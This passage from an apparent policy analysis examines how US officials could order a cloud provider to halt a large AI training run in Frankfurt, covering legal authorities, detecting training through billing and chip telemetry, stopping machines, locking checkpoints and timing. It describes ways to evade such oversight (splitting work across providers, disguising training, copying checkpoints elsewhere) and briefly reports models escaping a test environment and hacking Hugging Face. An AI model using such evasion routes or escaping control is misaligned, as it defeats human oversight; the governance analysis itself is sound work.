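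The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* discusses some ways around this. Officials could order companies to put other work ahead of dangerous models, although the memo says this would be a more aggressive use of Title I than any before it. It also mentions a proposal to give the government priority access to cloud computing in a crisis. In theory, officials could place a priority order for the same 20,000 chips, displacing the customer.

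This trick has several weaknesses. At $2 per chip-hour, the government would pay $960,000 a day for computing it did not need, and a judge might doubt that the contract promoted national defence. Title I is aimed at American companies, but a German subsidiary runs the region. The customer would also keep its checkpoints and could continue training elsewhere. The DPA's future is uncertain too. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) says that Congress had extended it only to 30 September 2026, though CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was still planning to spend DPA money on fuel production in October.

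Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. § 606) looks more promising in one respect, because it lets the president close facilities as well as take control of them in a war or national emergency. The power covers radio stations, as well as devices that emit electromagnetic radiation and are suitable as navigational aids beyond five miles. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this definition could arguably include data centres, but that using it this way would be unprecedented. A court would also have to accept that a 1934 radio law applied to computers in Germany, despite the presumption that American statutes don't apply abroad.

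### Finding the run

The provider would start with its customer records. Anyone renting 20,000 chips has an account, a contract and a reservation for particular machines. Providers often bill by the chip-hour and so have to track usage, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out. If the order named the customer, the provider could find that customer's machines and storage by searching a database, probably within minutes.

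Officials might instead know only that somebody in the region was training a dangerous model. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) explains how billing data can narrow the search. The provider looks for customers renting many advanced chips joined by a fast network, then uses the rental time to work out how large a model they could have trained. Providers indicated in six interviews for the paper that they often already collect more detailed data about clusters to improve their services.

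An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in a number format commonly used for training. Running at full speed, 20,000 of them would take 58 days to reach 10^26 operations, the level at which Biden's revoked AI order required developers to report a training run. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, they would take about 145 days. The provider could therefore rule out a customer that had rented that many chips for only a month.

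Billing records cannot show whether the chips are training a model or answering users' questions, but routine measurements from the chips can help. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes software that distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It used nine readings that Nvidia chips report, including power draw, temperature and memory use, and did not look at the customer's code, data or weights. It was almost as accurate with only five seconds of readings.

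That result is impressive, but the software also wrongly identified about 3% of other work as training. In a wide search, that would mean about 30 false alarms for every 1,000 jobs that were not training. The software was also less reliable when training was disguised. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise and caught fewer than 90% of cases in five of them. Their largest machines had eight chips, so the experiments do not show how well the method would work on a cluster of thousands.

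Measuring electricity from outside the chip has given mixed results. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a sensor that sampled one chip's power draw ten million times a second and identified the type of work with 97% accuracy. But *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested detection rules on five kinds of load that only resembled training, including a chatbot receiving requests in regular bursts, and the rules classified all five as training. A provider should therefore use such measurements to support its account records, not as the sole reason to switch off a customer.

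Even with perfect measurements, the provider would not learn whether the model was dangerous. It would have to learn that from the developer's staff, an intelligence agency or someone who had tested the model. A customer can also divide its work among several accounts, providers or clusters, as *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes, and each provider sees only its own part. The run in this example is easier to find because all its chips are in one place.

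### Stopping the machines

In its white paper on fault isolation, AWS (2024) says it separates the control plane from the data plane, the machines that do the customer's work, and keeps the data plane simpler so that it fails less often. According to AWS's *Static stability*, a machine that has started does not need the control plane to "stay running, or to start running again after a reboot".

AWS also designs its regions to survive one another's failures. When it opened its second region, in Ireland, it considered running a single seamless network across the world. It chose separate regions because it worried that errors would spread from one to another, as All Things Distributed's *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS* (2018) recounts.

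Cutting Frankfurt's connection to the United States would therefore leave the chips computing. To stop them, an engineer in Seattle can send a command over the network to the control plane in Frankfurt, which carries it out. If the connection is down, someone in Germany must send the command or switch off the power by hand. Briefly cutting the power would not be enough, because the machines could restart and the customer's software could resume from its last checkpoint.

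Regions are less independent in practice than this design suggests. theCUBE Research attributes the AWS outage of October 2025 to customers' and services' reliance on the northern Virginia region to check identities, find other services and coordinate commands. A training run that needed one of those functions might well have failed, but one that used only the chips, network and storage in its own region would probably have continued. A developer worried about a suspension order could design a run that way.

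If each machine held eight chips, the imagined cluster would have 2,500 machines. The chips in a typical large training run exchange results after every step, so losing a few machines halts the whole job. But the customer could soon restart the job on the rest, and its software might automatically request replacements. The provider should therefore block the customer from starting new machines first, then stop all 2,500.

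Customers often keep checkpoints in S3, Amazon's storage service. With AWS's standard tools, locking that storage depends on northern Virginia, although the command to stop the machines takes effect through Frankfurt. AWS lists the S3 operations that depend on Virginia even when the files are elsewhere. They include changing who may read a storage area, blocking public access to it and setting up automatic copies in another region. AWS staff may have internal tools that work differently.

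This division would help a German government that wanted the run to continue. If it cut the region's outside connections in time, commands from Seattle could not stop the chips, and changes that depended on Virginia could not lock the storage. German technicians could also replace broken machines, because the control plane that launches them is in Frankfurt. If the staff were willing to help, the run might last considerably longer in isolation than if every repair depended on the United States.

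### What the customer would lose

If the customer's software saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, an abrupt stop loses 15 minutes of work on average. Across 20,000 chips, that is 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000 of rent at $2 per chip-hour. At worst, the stop would come just before the next checkpoint and the customer would lose twice as much. Either loss is trivial for a company paying $960,000 a day.

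The serious harm is having no chips afterwards, and its severity depends on whether the customer can take its latest checkpoint to another provider. To resume training, the checkpoint must contain more than the model's weights. One common arrangement uses 14 bytes for each parameter (a number the model learns): two for the compact version used in most calculations, four for a more precise copy, and eight for two running averages used to calculate the next adjustment.

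A model with a trillion parameters would therefore have a full state of 14 terabytes, or 112 trillion bits. Copying it would take about 19 minutes at 100 gigabits a second, or just over three hours at 10 gigabits a second. The compact weights alone are two terabytes, which the faster connection could carry in under three minutes. They would be enough to use the half-trained model, or to continue training it with some disruption.

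An order that stopped the chips but left the storage open would therefore achieve very little against a developer that could move elsewhere. Within 20 minutes, the developer could have a complete copy of the model outside the provider's reach, with the loss of 15 minutes of training. It would still need to find another 20,000 chips, which could take weeks or months, but the government would have no further control over the model. If officials were worried that a foreign government would obtain the model, stopping the chips might even cause the developer to move it somewhere less secure.

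A careful developer could prepare for this by sending every checkpoint to a second provider. That would need an average speed of 62 gigabits a second, well within the capacity of a 100-gigabit connection, and the newest complete copy would never be more than about 49 minutes old. AWS does not copy customers' data between regions unless they ask it to, so it could check its own settings for copies in other regions and lock those too, but it could do nothing about a copy at a French company.

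### The terms of the order

These technical facts determine much of what the order should contain. For the European company or the Dutch subsidiary, the main terms might be:

- The American parent company must stop the workload, using whatever authority it has over its subsidiaries and employees.
- The order applies to the listed accounts, machines and storage, to copies in the provider's other regions, and to any new account that the provider knows the same customer is using.
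- The provider must first prevent anyone from copying or deleting the checkpoints, then stop every machine without warning the customer. It has six hours from receiving the order.
- The provider must keep the checkpoints unchanged and may not open them or give them to the government under this order.
- The provider must keep the order secret until the machines have stopped, then immediately give the customer a copy and the government's reasons.
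- The order ends after 14 days unless the Secretary of Commerce renews it in writing. When it ends, the customer gets back its checkpoints and its reserved chips.

Addressing the order only to the parent avoids the argument over subsidiaries that Washington had with Europe in 1982. The order should work as long as engineers in the United States can reach the control plane. If they cannot, the parent would have to instruct its German managers, and naming the subsidiary too would give those managers little more reason to obey.

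An order that lists accounts is safer than one that describes a kind of workload, such as "any training run above 10^26 operations". Given only a description, the provider would have to decide which customers fit it and might shut down the wrong one.

Giving the customer a few minutes to save a final checkpoint would preserve only $10,000 of computing on average, and the warning could help the customer interfere with the shutdown. It could also be dangerous if the model itself was the threat, because it might give the model advance notice. According to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

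The order is a pause because the customer's chips stay reserved for it. Renting 20,000 idle chips for 14 days would cost $13.4 million. If the order does not specify who pays, the provider will want to rent the chips to someone else, and the customer could then win its case and still have no chips to train on. It would be fairest for the government to pay, which would also discourage it from renewing the order without a good reason.

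Secrecy is useful only until the machines stop. After that, it would mainly make it harder for the customer to sue. AWS's customer agreement also allows an immediate suspension only "on notice". The June controls on Anthropic are a poor example to follow. Spencer Fane points out that the government imposed and lifted them without notifying the businesses that depended on Anthropic's models, and Anthropic complained that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. A president must publish the declaration of a new emergency, but could describe the threat in general terms and sign the declaration as the provider receives its instructions.

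Officials would probably resist the 14-day limit, because an order with no end date gives them more bargaining power. Lutnick had Anthropic's promises before he wrote that a licence was "no longer required", in the letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). But such an order also lets officials leave a company without its chips indefinitely while they decide what they want, and a court might view more favourably an order that required them to reconsider.

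### How long earlier measures took to work

The table shows how long each earlier measure took to interrupt a service, payment or delivery.

| Case | Legal act | Time until the interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian deposits, 1979 | IEEPA freeze | Immediate |
| Dresser France, 1982 | Export controls | Never. It shipped the first compressors 65 days after the rules took effect |
| Sensor Nederland, 1982 | Export controls | It withheld the goods, but a Dutch court ordered delivery after 87 days |
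| Libyan deposits in London, 1986 | IEEPA freeze | Immediate |
| Microsoft's emails in Ireland, 2013 | Search warrant | No interruption. Microsoft withheld the data for over four years |
| Bank Melli's telephone lines, 2018 | US designation | Telekom Deutschland cancelled the contracts the same month, but a court kept the lines open |
| TikTok, 2020 | IEEPA ban on listed dealings | Never. Judges blocked the bans |
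| Amsterdam Trade Bank, 2022 | US designation | 8 days |
| Cloud services to Russia, 2024 | IEEPA ban on services | 92 days' notice, though many providers had already withdrawn |
| ICC prosecutor, 2025 | US designation | Unknown, at most about three months |
| Nayara Energy, 2025 | EU sanctions | 4 days |
| Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Is-informed letter | Less than 5 hours |
| Chinese-owned users of chips abroad, November 2026 | BIS rule | Up to 90 days for existing customers |

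The fastest measures required a company to do something simple that was entirely within its power, such as refusing a payment or withdrawing its own product. Some others were slow because governments allowed time for an orderly end. The Pentagon also allowed a six-month transition when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026 (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*).

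None of these cases involved stopping a customer's computation on thousands of rented machines. The Anthropic case is the best guide to how quickly a technology company's lawyers and engineers can act on a single letter. The sanctions cases better illustrate a provider's caution about its customers, though Microsoft did not face a deadline measured in hours.

### Three estimates

The rough estimates below separate the time to draft an order, the time from its delivery to the provider's decision to act, and the time to stop the machines.

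| | Willing provider | Provider that goes to court first | Cloud run by a European partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 1 to 3 days for the Dutch subsidiary, 1 to 2 weeks for the European company | The same | The same |
| Service and legal review | 2 to 6 hours | 2 to 5 days if the judge refuses to help, weeks or months otherwise | Hours for the American supplier, but the order does not bind the operator |
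| Technical work | 1 to 3 hours | 1 to 3 hours | The supplier probably cannot send a stop command |
| Total after delivery | 3 to 9 hours | 2 to 5 days, or possibly never | Probably not before the run finishes |

Drafting could be much faster if officials had a text ready, as Carter did in 1979 and the Commerce Department may have had in June 2026. Drafting would take longest for the European company because lawyers would have to justify a new emergency aimed at a firm in an allied country. A letter to the American laboratory could be ready within a day, though it would depend on the laboratory's cooperation.

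#### A willing provider

Suppose the Commerce Department delivers the order for the Dutch subsidiary to the provider's head office in Seattle at 9 a.m. on Friday. In Frankfurt it is already 6 p.m., and most of the people who could object are going home for the weekend. The day might then go as follows, in Seattle time:

- From 9 a.m. to noon, lawyers check the order and telephone the department about anything unclear. A few engineers match the listed accounts to machines, storage and copies in other regions.
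- At noon, engineers lock the checkpoints and block the customer from starting new machines.
- At 12:10 p.m., they begin stopping all 2,500 machines in Frankfurt.
- By 1:30 p.m., they have confirmed that nothing has restarted, and the provider sends the customer its copy of the order. In Frankfurt it is 10:30 p.m.

The shutdown would therefore begin four and a half hours after the order was delivered. By then the cluster would have done about 63,000 more chip-hours of training, nearly all of it during the legal review. The commands might take only minutes, but engineers who have never stopped a customer of this size would want to check the list carefully, because a mistake could shut down a hospital's systems.

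The upper estimate of nine hours allows for a longer argument among the lawyers, or for an approval rule like Microsoft's. If the rule covered this kind of command, an employee in Europe would have to agree late on a Friday night to stop a customer's work on the US government's instructions. That employee might refuse or call the German government.

#### A provider that goes to court first

A provider that wanted to resist could ask a federal judge for a temporary restraining order, a short emergency ban on enforcing the government's order. The judge might hold a hearing within a day or two. If the judge had to read classified evidence, a decision could take most of a week. If the judge refused the request, the provider would probably stop the run the same day. If the judge blocked the government's order, the case could last longer than the training run.

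Five days of delay would give the customer 2.4 million more chip-hours and, at the earlier estimate of $1.92 million a day, add $9.6 million to the provider's maximum civil penalty. Providers would also risk prosecution, so most would probably stop the machines first and sue afterwards. A lawsuit filed before the shutdown would also alert the customer unless the court kept it secret.

A sensible compromise would be for the provider to lock the checkpoints at once but keep the chips running until the judge ruled. The customer would lose no computing time and could not copy the model out of the provider's storage. The provider would also have to restrict the cluster's outside connections, since the running machines hold the model in memory. This would remove most of the danger if the government was worried about who would obtain the model. It would be much less acceptable if officials thought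 the model was trying to escape or that further training would make it dangerous.

#### A cloud run by a European partner

If the run were on a cloud like Bleu or Delos, Microsoft could receive the order on Friday morning and comply fully by lunchtime without stopping any chips. The developer could probably finish its run before the loss of American updates and support mattered. On Amazon's separate cloud in Brandenburg, stopping the run might take several days, unless the German government prevented it.

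The quickest way to stop a run on a partner's cloud would be to persuade the host country's government to act. If the evidence convinced German officials and their law gave them a suitable power, they could order the operator to stop the machines that day. Local staff would then have a legal duty to help, and the United States would not need an emergency order.
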